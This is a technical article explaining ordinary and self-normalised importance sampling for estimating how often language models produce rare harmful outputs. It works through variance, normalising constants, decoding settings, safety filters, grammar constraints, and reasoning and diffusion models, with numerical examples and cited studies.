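# Self-normalised importance sampling for estimating rare harmful-output rates of language models

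## Rare harmful outputs and importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. It is most useful for rare events. For these, the analyst samples from a distribution in which the event is common, then weights each sample to correct for the difference between the two distributions. Self-normalised importance sampling (SNIS) is the variant used when the analyst knows the probabilities only up to a constant factor. Since 2024 researchers have applied methods of this family to language models to estimate how often a model produces a harmful output, when the true rate may be one in ten thousand samples or one in a million.

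Importance sampling comes from the physics of nuclear shielding, where Herman Kahn and Gerald Goertzel needed to calculate how neutrons and gamma rays weaken as they pass through a thick shield. In *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, Andral (2022) finds the idea in papers the two wrote in June 1949, where it is called "quota sampling", and finds the name "importance sampling" in print from 1950.

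### What the harmful-output rate measures

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt c and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a complete output x = (t₁, …, tₙ) is the product of the steps:

p(x | c) = p(t₁ | c) × p(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

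For a fixed prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over token sequences, the target distribution p. This distribution depends on both the model's parameters and the decoding settings. Changing the temperature, for example, flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities, which changes p and every rate computed from it.

Let A be the set of harmful outputs. Nobody can list A, so an evaluation needs a judge: a classifier or a second language model that reads an output and returns h(x) = 1 if it counts as harmful and h(x) = 0 if it does not. The harmful-output rate μ is the probability that one draw from p falls in A:

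μ = Σ p(x | c) h(x), summed over all outputs x

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate this quantity in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Their judge for harmful requests scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Changing this threshold would change A and μ.

This μ is defined for a single prompt. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants the average of μ over the prompts that users will send. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, separate the two when they classify recent work. Some papers fix the prompt and study the randomness in the model's sampling, while others study the randomness in which prompt arrives. Their own experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token,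 so the only randomness is in the choice of prompt.

The distinction matters in practice because μ can change enormously between prompts that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 harmful queries 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one query to Phi-4, the estimated rate rose from 5.0 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording to 1.5 × 10⁻³ in the worst paraphrase. A tiny μ for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the rate across a population of users. The algebra below applies to both kinds of rate, since one can treat the prompt and output together as a single random draw. From here on, the prompt is fixed and the notation omits c.

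### Why counting fails

By July 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them sent one message a day, a harmful-output rate of one in a million would mean a thousand harmful outputs daily. Before release, an evaluator has to estimate such a rate from a far smaller sample.

The obvious approach is direct sampling: draw N outputs from p, let the judge read them, and report the harmful fraction. The result is unbiased, meaning that it equals μ on average over many repetitions. Each verdict is a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability μ and has variance μ(1 − μ), so the average of N verdicts has variance μ(1 − μ)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by μ gives the relative error:

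relative error = √((1 − μ)/(μN)) ≈ 1/√(μN)

The product μN is the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample. Accuracy depends only on this number, not on the number of harmless outputs. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 harmful outputs, and therefore about 100/μ samples (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). That is 10⁸ samples for μ = 10⁻⁶ and 10¹¹ for μ = 10⁻⁹. At 300 tokens per output, 10⁸ samples come to 30 billion tokens for one prompt.

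Smaller samples usually contain no harmful outputs, so the estimated rate is zero. With μ = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 samples, this happens 99% of the time. Observing no harmful outputs in N samples rules out only rates above about 3/N at 95% confidence.

Safety evaluations have often drawn only one or a few answers per prompt. Angell and colleagues tested how much this misses, using five safety-trained models and 313 openly harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. They used no jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's safety training). They ran each query on each model once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.0.

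| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even the models' ranking depended on the number of samples per query. Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful outputs for fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few samples per query, but for more queries past a thousand samples.

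Some of the gap between the two columns may come from the decoding rule rather than the number of tries, because a greedy answer is not a draw from p. The right-hand column is also not corrected for the judge's errors. Still, the table strongly suggests that many prompts have small, positive μ. It gives little information about how small. A query with μ = 10⁻⁴ has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, and a query with μ = 10⁻⁶ has a 1% chance. The 82% of queries on which Olmo-3-7B never gave a harmful answer may have rates anywhere from zero to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Where harm did appear, the count is often too low for a precise estimate, even with more than three million answers per model. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 put the rate at 10⁻³, with a 95% interval from about 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³.

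OpenAI has met the same limit when estimating rates over a population of prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method called Deployment Simulation, which takes real conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, has the new model write the next reply, and has a grader model label that reply. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments. The forecasts were useful for misbehaviour of ordinary frequency, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

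A new kind of misbehaviour must occur at an even higher rate to be discovered. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. In a sample of about 700,000, a type needs a true rate of roughly 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, to have a 99.5% chance of appearing that often. For known categories with no occurrences, they add half a count to avoid forecasting zero. In a sample of 700,000, this gives a forecast of about 7 × 10⁻⁷, which depends only on the sample size and would be the same even if the true rate were 10⁻⁹. They write that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million. They suggest that future versions skew the sample towards misbehaviour and then correct for the skew.

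Red-teamers, who search for prompts that make a model fail, commonly skew sampling towards failures without correcting for it. They find severe failures quickly, but as Eshra and colleagues point out, their search doesn't show how probable those failures are. Importance sampling adds the correction needed to estimate that probability.

### The ordinary estimator

Choose a second distribution over outputs, the proposal q, under which harm is common. It might be the same model after someone has steered or fine-tuned it to comply with harmful requests. Now multiply and divide each term of μ by q(x):

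μ = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x) = E_q[w(x) h(x)], where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

E_q stands for the average over draws from q, and w(x) is the importance weight. An output that the proposal produces a thousand times as often as the target does gets a weight of 1/1000. The identity turns into an estimator once one replaces the average by a sample x₁, …, x_N drawn from q:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)

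This is ordinary importance sampling. It is unbiased because, by the identity, each term has expected value μ, so their mean does too.

The derivation requires q(x) to be positive wherever p(x)h(x) is positive. If the target can produce a harmful output x with q(x) = 0, that output drops out of the sum. The estimate then converges to the rate of the remaining harmful outputs, which is too low, and the error can't be detected from the sample. Angell and colleagues require q to be positive wherever p is, a stronger condition that the self-normalised estimator needs. Owen calls this the "safe harbour" because it works for any choice of h. A proposal can satisfy the condition and still fail in practice. If a harmful output has p = 10⁻⁶ and q = 10⁻¹², its weight is a million, and almost no sample of feasible size will contain it. The estimate is too low until the output appears, at which point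 it jumps sharply.

How well the method works depends on the variance, which is σ²/N with

σ² = Σ p(x)²/q(x) − μ², summed over x in A

This formula simplifies when the proposal produces harmful answers with probability a and keeps the target's proportions within A, so that an answer twice as likely as another under p is also twice as likely under q. Every harmful sample then has the same weight, μ/a, and the relative error is √((1 − a)/(aN)). Direct sampling is the case a = μ. For a harmful-output rate of one in a million, a relative error of 10% takes 10⁸ samples with direct sampling and 100 with a = 1/2.

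Raising a to 1 removes the error altogether. The proposal is then

q⋆(x) = p(x) h(x)/μ

which is the target restricted to A and scaled up to sum to one. Every sample has weight μ, so a single one gives the exact answer. Unfortunately the formula for q⋆ contains μ. Elvira and Martino (2021), in *Advances in Importance Sampling*, make this point in general terms: the constant needed to write down the perfect proposal is the very integral that the analyst wants. One could sample from q⋆ without knowing μ, by drawing from the target and throwing away everything harmless, but each surviving sample would cost about 1/μ draws, which is direct sampling again.

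The perfect proposal is still a useful guide, because it shows that a proposal must produce harmful outputs often and that they must be of the kind the target would produce. Owen gives an example from project planning. A software project has ten tasks of random length and takes 18 days on average, and the aim is to estimate how often it takes more than 70. Direct sampling produced two such overruns in 10,000 runs. Owen's first proposal made all ten tasks four times as long, which made overruns common, but one run out of 10,000 carried 43% of the total weight. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted sample is worth, was 4.9. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. With 200,000 runs, this gave a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and a standard error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the variance was about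 1,200 times lower than that of direct sampling. The first proposal had also lengthened six tasks that had little to do with the event. Similarly, a language model pushed hard towards harm may give harmful answers that are unlike anything the target would write.

### An example with four outputs

In a simple example, a model can give only four answers to a prompt, and two of them are harmful. The table lists each answer's probability under the target and under a proposal, and the resulting weight.

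| Output | Harmful? | p | q | w = p/q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | no | 0.9000 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Harmless answer | no | 0.0980 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Vague harmful answer | yes | 0.0015 | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| Detailed harmful answer | yes | 0.0005 | 0.2 | 0.0025 |

The true rate is μ = 0.0015 + 0.0005 = 0.002. The average of wh under the proposal is 0.3 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.0025, which is also 0.002, as expected from the identity.

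Suppose ten draws from q give four refusals, one harmless answer, two vague harmful answers and three detailed ones. The refusals and the harmless answer contribute nothing, so the estimate is (2 × 0.005 + 3 × 0.0025)/10 = 0.00175, an eighth below the true rate of 0.002. Ten draws from the target would contain no harmful outputs 98% of the time. The per-sample variance is σ² = 0.3 × 0.005² + 0.2 × 0.0025² − 0.002² = 4.75 × 10⁻⁶, so a relative error of 10% takes about 119 samples from q, compared with 49,900 from the target.

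The perfect proposal puts 0.75 on the vague harmful answer and 0.25 on the detailed one, which makes both weights 0.002. A proposal that never produces the detailed answer, say with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0, violates the support condition. The weight of the vague answer becomes 0.00375, and the average of wh is 0.4 × 0.00375 = 0.0015. This is a quarter below the true rate of 0.002, and drawing more samples will not correct it.

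### The normalising constant

All of this assumed that the analyst can compute the probabilities p(x) and q(x). Often an analyst has only an unnormalised density p̃(x), which gives positive scores that are proportional to the probabilities but do not sum to one. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores, called the normalising constant Z, gives the probability p(x) = p̃(x)/Z.

In the example, the scores might be 1800, 196, 3 and 1, which are in the same proportions as the target probabilities and sum to Z = 2000. Using these scores in place of p in the ordinary estimator gives an average of 0.3 × (3/0.3) + 0.2 × (1/0.2) = 4. This is Zμ, so recovering μ = 0.002 from it requires knowing Z.

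A rate of 4 looks wrong, but the mistake is harder to spot when the proposal is also given as scores, for instance 60, 40, 60 and 40, with a normalising constant of 200. Each weight p̃(x)/q̃(x) is then too large by the ratio of the two constants, 2000/200 = 10, and the estimator converges to 0.02. This is a plausible harmful-output rate, but it is ten times the true one. Drawing more samples does not correct the error, because the estimator still converges to 0.02.

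Finding Z for four outputs only requires adding four numbers, but for outputs of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the sum has 10⁵⁰⁰ terms. Bayesian statistics has long had the same problem, because the probability of a hypothesis given some data is easy to write down up to a constant, but the constant is an integral over all hypotheses. Elvira and Martino note that Z is unknown in most models of interest, and they restrict the ordinary estimator to cases where it is known. In *Optimality in importance sampling*, Llorente and Martino (2025) make the same division, using the ordinary estimator when Z is known and the self-normalised one when it is unknown. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights, so the constants cancel.

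## When output probabilities are known only up to a constant

Most language models have no unknown constant to cancel. The usual token-by-token kind, called autoregressive, computes a score s(v) at every step for each token v in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax:

p(v | earlier tokens) = exp s(v) / Σ exp s(v′), summed over all tokens v′ in the vocabulary

The softmax denominator is a normalising constant, but it sums only over the vocabulary, and the model already computes it to choose each token. For a 100-token output and a vocabulary of 100,000, these sums have ten million terms in total, whereas a sum over every possible 100-token sequence would have 10⁵⁰⁰.

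Because each step sums to one, so do the probabilities of whole outputs. For outputs of two tokens, summing over the second token first gives

Σ p(t₁) p(t₂ | t₁) = Σ p(t₁) × 1 = 1

and the same step, repeated from the last token backwards, covers longer outputs. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) puts this as a general rule: local normalisation implies overall normalisation. So for a model whose weights the analyst holds, p(x) is an exact product and Z = 1.

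### Decoding settings

The common decoding settings change p, but it can still be computed exactly because renormalising needs only a sum over the vocabulary. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) writes all these settings as transformations of the next-token distribution. Temperature τ raises every token's probability to the power 1/τ and divides by the new total. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and divides by their combined probability. Top-p (nucleus) sampling does the same with the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), systems that combine the settings typically apply temperature before top-p, and an analyst who recomputes p(x) has to follow the software's order.

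Truncation can reduce the rate of a rare event to zero. Suppose a model opens its answer with a refusal with probability 0.97, a neutral phrase with probability 0.0299 and a compliant phrase with probability 0.0001. Top-p sampling at 0.99 keeps only the first two openings, so answers that begin with the compliant phrase get probability zero. If all the harmful answers begin that way, the harmful-output rate falls from at most 10⁻⁴ to zero. Truncating the target causes no bias in importance sampling, since outputs the target can't produce get weight zero, but truncating the proposal is dangerous because it can violate the support condition.

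Exactness also depends on the software reporting the right probabilities. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes two ways this can fail. With top-p sampling, the reported probabilities may differ from those used to draw the token. Storing an output as text and tokenising it again may also change the tokens, which storing the token identifiers avoids. Different programs can also assign different probabilities with identical model weights. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the engine that generates text with the one that trains the model. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap in a token's log-probability was small, but the largest gaps came close to 1.0. A gap of 1.0 at a single token changes an output's weight by a factor of about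 2.7. Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't remove these errors, because they vary from output to output.

### Reweighting whole outputs

An unknown Z appears when the target reweights whole outputs of a model rather than single tokens. Write p₀ for the original model, whose probabilities are exact, and g(x) ≥ 0 for a factor that depends on the complete output. Then

p(x) = p₀(x) g(x)/Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x) g(x) = E_p₀[g(x)]

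The analyst can compute p₀(x)g(x) for any given output, but the sum for Z runs over all possible outputs. The second expression for Z is an average over outputs of p₀. Since the analyst can sample from p₀, Z may be easy to estimate.

Sequence-level temperature is one example. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) studied the power distribution, which is proportional to p₀(x)^α with α > 1, so g(x) = p₀(x)^(α−1). It makes probable outputs more probable, and sampling approximately from it brought base models' reasoning scores close to those of models trained with reinforcement learning, and above them on some tasks. A developer might therefore want to estimate the harmful-output rate of a power distribution.

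The power distribution differs from the one produced by token-level temperature at τ = 1/α. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, a model writes ab with probability 0.4, and ba and bb with probability 0.3 each. With α = 2, the squared probabilities are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, which sum to Z = 0.34, so the power distribution gives ab a probability of 0.16/0.34 = 0.47. Token-level temperature squares the probabilities of the first token, 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, and renormalises them before sampling the next token, so a (and hence ab) has a probability of 0.16/0.52 = 0.31. This sharpened model is more likely to start with b than with a, although both outputs that start with b are less probable than ab under the original model.

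*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains the difference between token-level temperature and the power distribution by their denominators. Token-level temperature divides p₀(x)^α by a product of per-step constants, each of which depends on the preceding tokens. In this example, the product is 0.52 for ab and 0.26 for ba and bb. The power distribution instead divides p₀(x)^α by the same constant, 0.34, for every output. Computing that constant requires a sum over all outputs, while each per-step constant requires only a sum over the vocabulary.

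Karan and Du sample with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a rewritten ending and accepts or rejects it according to a ratio of probabilities in which Z cancels. The algorithm reaches the power distribution only in the limit of many steps. After a finite number, the software draws from a different distribution, whose density is hard to compute. An importance sampling estimate with p₀(x)^α as the target therefore gives the harm rate under the power distribution, which could be quite different from the software's actual rate when one output in a million is harmful.

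### Models trained on a reward

The same distinction between an ideal distribution and the software that approximates it matters for reinforcement learning. A common training objective rewards a model π for high-scoring outputs and penalises it for moving away from a reference model p₀:

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π, p₀)

Here r(x) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL(π, p₀) = E_π[log π(x) − log p₀(x)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best possible π looks like. Define

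π⋆(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z

Substituting this into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π⋆). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π⋆ and positive otherwise, so π⋆ maximises J. It has the form above with g(x) = exp(r(x)/β), and Z is unknown.

In the four-output example from the previous section, we give the refusal and the harmless answer a reward of 1 and the two harmful answers a reward of 0, and we set β = 0.2. The harmless outputs then have g = e⁵ ≈ 148.4 and the harmful ones have g = 1. So Z = 0.998 × 148.4 + 0.002 × 1 ≈ 148.1, and the harmful-output rate falls from 0.002 to 0.002/148.1 ≈ 1.35 × 10⁻⁵.

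It would be a mistake to conclude that a model trained in this way has an unknown constant. Training adjusts the parameters of a network that still ends in a softmax, so the trained model's probabilities are as exact as those of the model it started from. Korbak and colleagues describe the training as an approximation to π⋆, which may lie outside the set of distributions that the network can represent at all. Anyone assessing a released model wants the rate of the trained model, and for this Z never enters. The tilted optimum is the right target only for questions about the objective itself, such as how much harm would remain if training succeeded perfectly. (Tilting towards harm instead produces a proposal, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use tilted proposals whose constants they have to estimate.)

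How hard Z is to estimate depends on how much g varies under p₀. In the example, g is nearly always 148.4, and 100 draws from p₀ estimate Z with a relative error of about 0.4%. Suppose that g = 1 for almost every output, but one output in a million has g = 10⁸. Then Z ≈ 1 + 100 = 101, but a sample of 10,000 outputs from p₀ would give an estimate of exactly 1 in 99% of cases. Estimating Z is then itself a rare-event problem. Power distributions can have the same problem, because p₀(x)^(α−1) may differ by many orders of magnitude between two long outputs.

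Energy-based models of text take the form p₀(x) exp(−E(x))/Z, where a second network computes the energy E from the complete output. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) built such models with a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, so Z has about 10¹⁸⁸ terms. To generate text, they drew a set of candidates from the language model and picked one with probability proportional to exp(−E), so the selection probabilities are self-normalised weights. The method is exact only in the limit of infinitely many candidates sampled without a top-k restriction. Generating exactly from the energy-based model token by token would require summing over all possible continuations to compute the next-token probabilities. For a general energy-based model, this sum is as intractable as Z itself (*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine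 Learning*, 2026). Autoregressive models avoid the sum by learning the next-token probabilities directly.

### A system that filters its outputs

For harmful-output rates the most practical case is probably a model with a safety filter. The system draws an output from p₀, a classifier checks it, and if the classifier rejects the output the system draws again. Let f(x) = 1 if x passes and 0 if it doesn't. The distribution of delivered outputs is p₀(x)f(x)/Z, and Z is now simply the probability that an output passes. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that such a system needs 1/Z draws on average for each output it accepts. The harmful-output rate is

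μ = P(harm and pass)/P(pass)

with both probabilities taken under p₀.

Suppose p₀ gives a harmful output once in 100,000 draws, the filter catches 90% of those, and 95% of all outputs pass. The numerator is 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶, and the harmful-output rate among outputs that pass is 10⁻⁶/0.95 ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the original harm rate by the overall pass rate would give a numerator of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, almost ten times too high, because harmful outputs pass much less often than others.

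The denominator is easy to estimate by direct sampling. With 10,000 draws and a pass rate of 95%, the relative error is √(0.05/(0.95 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.23%. The numerator is the probability of the rare event. Since p₀ is known exactly, ordinary importance sampling can estimate it by averaging w(x)h(x)f(x) over draws from a proposal q, with w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x). If this estimate has a relative error of 10%, dividing by the estimated pass rate raises the error to only about 10.003%. Ignoring Z would make the estimated rate only 5% too low.

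A low pass rate increases the number of draws needed to estimate the denominator, but also the number needed to run the system. Estimating Z to within 10% takes fewer than 100/Z draws, and the system uses 100/Z draws to deliver 100 outputs. Anyone with enough compute to run the system can therefore estimate Z. *ThinkSafe* (2026) provides some evidence on typical pass rates. In that study, reasoning models generated their own safety-training data and the classifier Llama-Guard-3 removed the unsafe answers. For harmful prompts, it removed between 0.16% of answers (Qwen3-8B) and 12.9% (R1-Distill-1.5B). These figures describe one generation set-up, and a stricter filter could well reject far more.

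Choosing a proposal for the numerator is harder, because the proposal needs to produce harmful outputs that pass the filter. If it produces blatant harm, the filter will often reject its outputs, and each rejected output contributes zero.

Small details of the filter change the formula. If the system replaces a rejected output with a fixed refusal instead of drawing again, μ is P(harm and pass), with no renormalisation. Many systems also stop after K attempts. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a filter that works token by token and, if all K candidates fail, takes the one with the highest safety score. If a system applies the same rule to whole outputs, with K = 3 and a pass rate of 95%, all three attempts fail with probability 0.05³ = 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. If one in a hundred of the outputs delivered after three failures is harmful, they add 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ to the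 rate, which is more than harmful outputs that pass the filter contribute. An analysis that assumes the system resamples until an output passes would therefore miss more than half of the total.

### Conditioning on a grammar

Developers often require outputs to follow a formal grammar, for example to be valid database queries. Two different distributions used in this setting have similar names. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them with a small example. A model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the grammar allows 00000 and all sixteen strings that begin with 1.

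Global conditioning restricts the model's distribution to valid strings and rescales it. Each of the 17 valid strings has probability 1/32 under the model, so their total probability is Z = 17/32, and rescaling gives each one 1/17. Token masking, the usual method, removes the tokens that would make the string invalid and renormalises at each step. Both first digits are allowed, so the model picks 0 half of the time, and every remaining digit must then be 0. Masking therefore gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

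Masked decoding needs only a sum over the permitted tokens at each step, so its probabilities can be computed exactly. Global conditioning is the filter problem with the grammar as the filter. Sampling from the conditioned distribution token by token requires knowing how likely each prefix is to end in a valid string. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) multiplies the model's probability for a token by the chance that the string will be valid after that token is added, then divides by the chance before it is added. For a first digit of 0 this gives the correct value, 1/2 × (1/16)/(17/32) = 1/17. In a realistic grammar, computing those chances requires summing over all continuations.

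Masked decoding can serve as a proposal for the globally conditioned target. In the example, 00000 gets the unnormalised weight (1/32)/(1/2) = 1/16, and each string that begins with 1 gets (1/32)/(1/32) = 1. The expected weight under masking is 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1 = 17/32, which is Z, so the average weight of the sampled strings estimates the constant. Loula and colleagues correct masked decoding with such weights and divide them by their sum.

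Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict the chance that an output will end up valid, and use its predictions to adjust the permitted tokens' probabilities before renormalising. The result is again an exactly normalised distribution that approximates one with an unknown Z. Measured by KL divergence, it was on average four to five times closer to the globally conditioned distribution than masking was.

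### When more than a constant is missing

In three other situations the analyst lacks p(x) for a different reason, and dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't help.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought z before the answer a, and the user often sees only the answer. The probability of the answer is p(a) = Σ p(z) p(a | z), summed over all possible chains. This sum is intractable, and self-normalisation can't cancel it because it differs for each answer. An analyst who runs the model doesn't need the sum, because the chain and the answer together form one token sequence with an exact probability. The analyst can weight each pair by p(z, a)/q(z, a) while the judge reads only a. Averaged over the chains that the proposal writes before a given answer, this weight equals p(a)/q(a), so the estimate remains unbiased. Weighting pairs does add variance, since two identical answers can have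 very different weights.

Diffusion language models have a similar problem. Most start from a fully masked text and fill in the masked positions over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. Many paths can lead to the same text, and *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that computing its exact likelihood requires a sum over all of them. Researchers usually compute the evidence lower bound (ELBO) on the log-likelihood instead. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) calls this bound empirically tight, which may be enough for training. *SPG* (2025) adds an upper bound, because lowering a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the likelihood itself falls.

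A bound on the log-likelihood can replace the true value in importance sampling only if the gap between them is the same for every output. Suppose the bound is too low, and the gap is 2 nats larger for harmful outputs than for harmless ones. Self-normalised importance sampling would then converge to a rate about e² ≈ 7.4 times too small. Harmful outputs are unusual for the model, so we have little reason to expect the same gap for them as for harmless outputs.

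The remedy is again to weight the whole path. In *Scalable Discrete Diffusion Samplers*, Sanokowski, Berghammer and colleagues (2025) do this for physical systems. They state that self-normalised importance sampling isn't directly applicable to diffusion models, because their likelihoods are infeasible to compute, so they use the exact joint probability of all the steps instead. On a 24 × 24 grid of magnetic spins, their best model's effective sample size was only about 1% of the samples drawn, but this was still far better than that of the autoregressive model they trained for comparison. For text, *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that one can compute the probability of a sampled path if it includes the choice of which positions to fill at each step as well as which tokens to put there.

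The third situation is a closed interface that returns text without probabilities. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* ruled out services such as OpenAI's for its method because they did not expose the distribution over the vocabulary. Importance sampling draws its outputs from a proposal, so it needs the target's probability for each one, including outputs the target may never have produced in any test. Samples from the target show what it tends to produce but don't provide these probabilities. If a proposal gives 500 harmful answers and the target's interface can't score them, those answers are compatible with any harmful-output rate for the target, including zero. Self-normalised importance sampling allows the scores to be wrong by one common factor, but it still needs scores. An interface that reports probabilities only for the text it has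 just generated isn't sufficient either, since the analyst has to submit the proposal's outputs and get their probabilities back. For targets without any scores, the analyst can still use direct sampling or methods that avoid density ratios.

### Which estimators can be computed

The table assumes that the proposal covers the target's outputs and that its probabilities are known exactly. "Separate estimates" means estimating Zμ and Z from different samples and dividing the first by the second. SNIS can be used wherever ordinary importance sampling can.

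| Target | What the analyst can compute | Estimators available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autoregressive model with token-level temperature, top-k or top-p | Exact p(x) | Direct sampling, ordinary importance sampling |
| Model trained by reinforcement learning | Exact p(x) | Direct sampling, ordinary importance sampling |
| Power distribution | p₀(x)^α; Z unknown and possibly hard to estimate | SNIS, separate estimates |
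| Optimum of reward training | p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β); difficulty of Z depends on the reward | SNIS, separate estimates |
| Energy-based model | p₀(x) exp(−E(x)); difficulty of Z depends on the energy | SNIS, separate estimates |
| System that resamples until a filter passes the output | p₀(x)f(x); Z is the pass rate | Direct sampling, SNIS, separate estimates (Z by direct sampling) |
| Grammar enforced by token masking | Exact p(x) | Direct sampling, ordinary importance sampling |
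| Grammar enforced by global conditioning | p₀(x) for valid outputs; Z is the valid share | Direct sampling with rejection, SNIS, separate estimates |
| Reasoning model, chain available | Exact p(z, a), but not p(a) | Direct sampling, ordinary importance sampling on chain and answer together |
| Diffusion language model | Exact probability of a path; only bounds for the text | Direct sampling, ordinary importance sampling on paths |
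| Closed interface without probabilities | Samples only | Direct sampling, methods without density ratios |

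## The case for self-normalising

The ordinary estimator converges to the wrong number if its weights are missing a constant factor. In the four-output example, it converges to 0.02 instead of 0.002. SNIS estimates the missing factor from the same sample and divides by it.

### A ratio of two averages

Draw x₁, …, x_N from the proposal and give each sample the weight w̃(x) = p̃(x)/q̃(x), using unnormalised densities for the target, the proposal or both. If their constants are Z_p and Z_q, every weight is wrong by the same factor c = Z_p/Z_q, so w̃(x) = c·w(x). As N grows, two averages over the sample settle down:

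(1/N) Σ w̃(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) → cμ

(1/N) Σ w̃(xᵢ) → c

The second limit holds because the exact weights average to one under the proposal: E_q[w] = Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1. Dividing the first average by the second gives the SNIS estimator:

μ̂ = Σ w̃(xᵢ) h(xᵢ) / Σ w̃(xᵢ)

The factor c appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels exactly in each sample. The estimator is also consistent, meaning it converges to μ as N grows.

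In the earlier example, ten draws gave four refusals, one harmless answer, two vague harmful answers and three detailed ones. With the unnormalised scores for both distributions, the weights are 30 for a refusal, 4.9 for the harmless answer, 0.05 for a vague harmful answer and 0.025 for a detailed one. The weights of the harmful answers sum to 0.175 and all ten weights sum to 125.075, so the estimate is 0.175/125.075, or 0.0014. Exact probabilities would make every weight ten times smaller and give the same estimate.

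The ordinary estimate from these draws, which needs the exact probabilities, was closer to the truth, at 0.00175. The proposal produces an average of three refusals in ten draws, but this sample has four. The extra refusal makes the total weight too large and the SNIS estimate too small. It doesn't affect the ordinary estimate, because refusals contribute zero to it.

For the same reason, SNIS has a stricter support condition. The proposal must be able to produce every output the target can produce, including the harmless ones. Otherwise, the second average converges to less than c.

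Even when the constants are known, normalising has the benefit that SNIS estimates of the harmful and harmless rates always sum to one. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, points out that ordinary estimates of complementary probabilities need not do so. From the ten draws above, the ordinary estimate of the harmless rate is 1.249, which is impossible for a probability.

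### Bias and variance

To find the error, set c = 1, which changes nothing because c cancels. Let U be the average of w(x)h(x) over the sample and V the average of w(x). Then

μ̂ − μ = U/V − μ = (U − μV)/V

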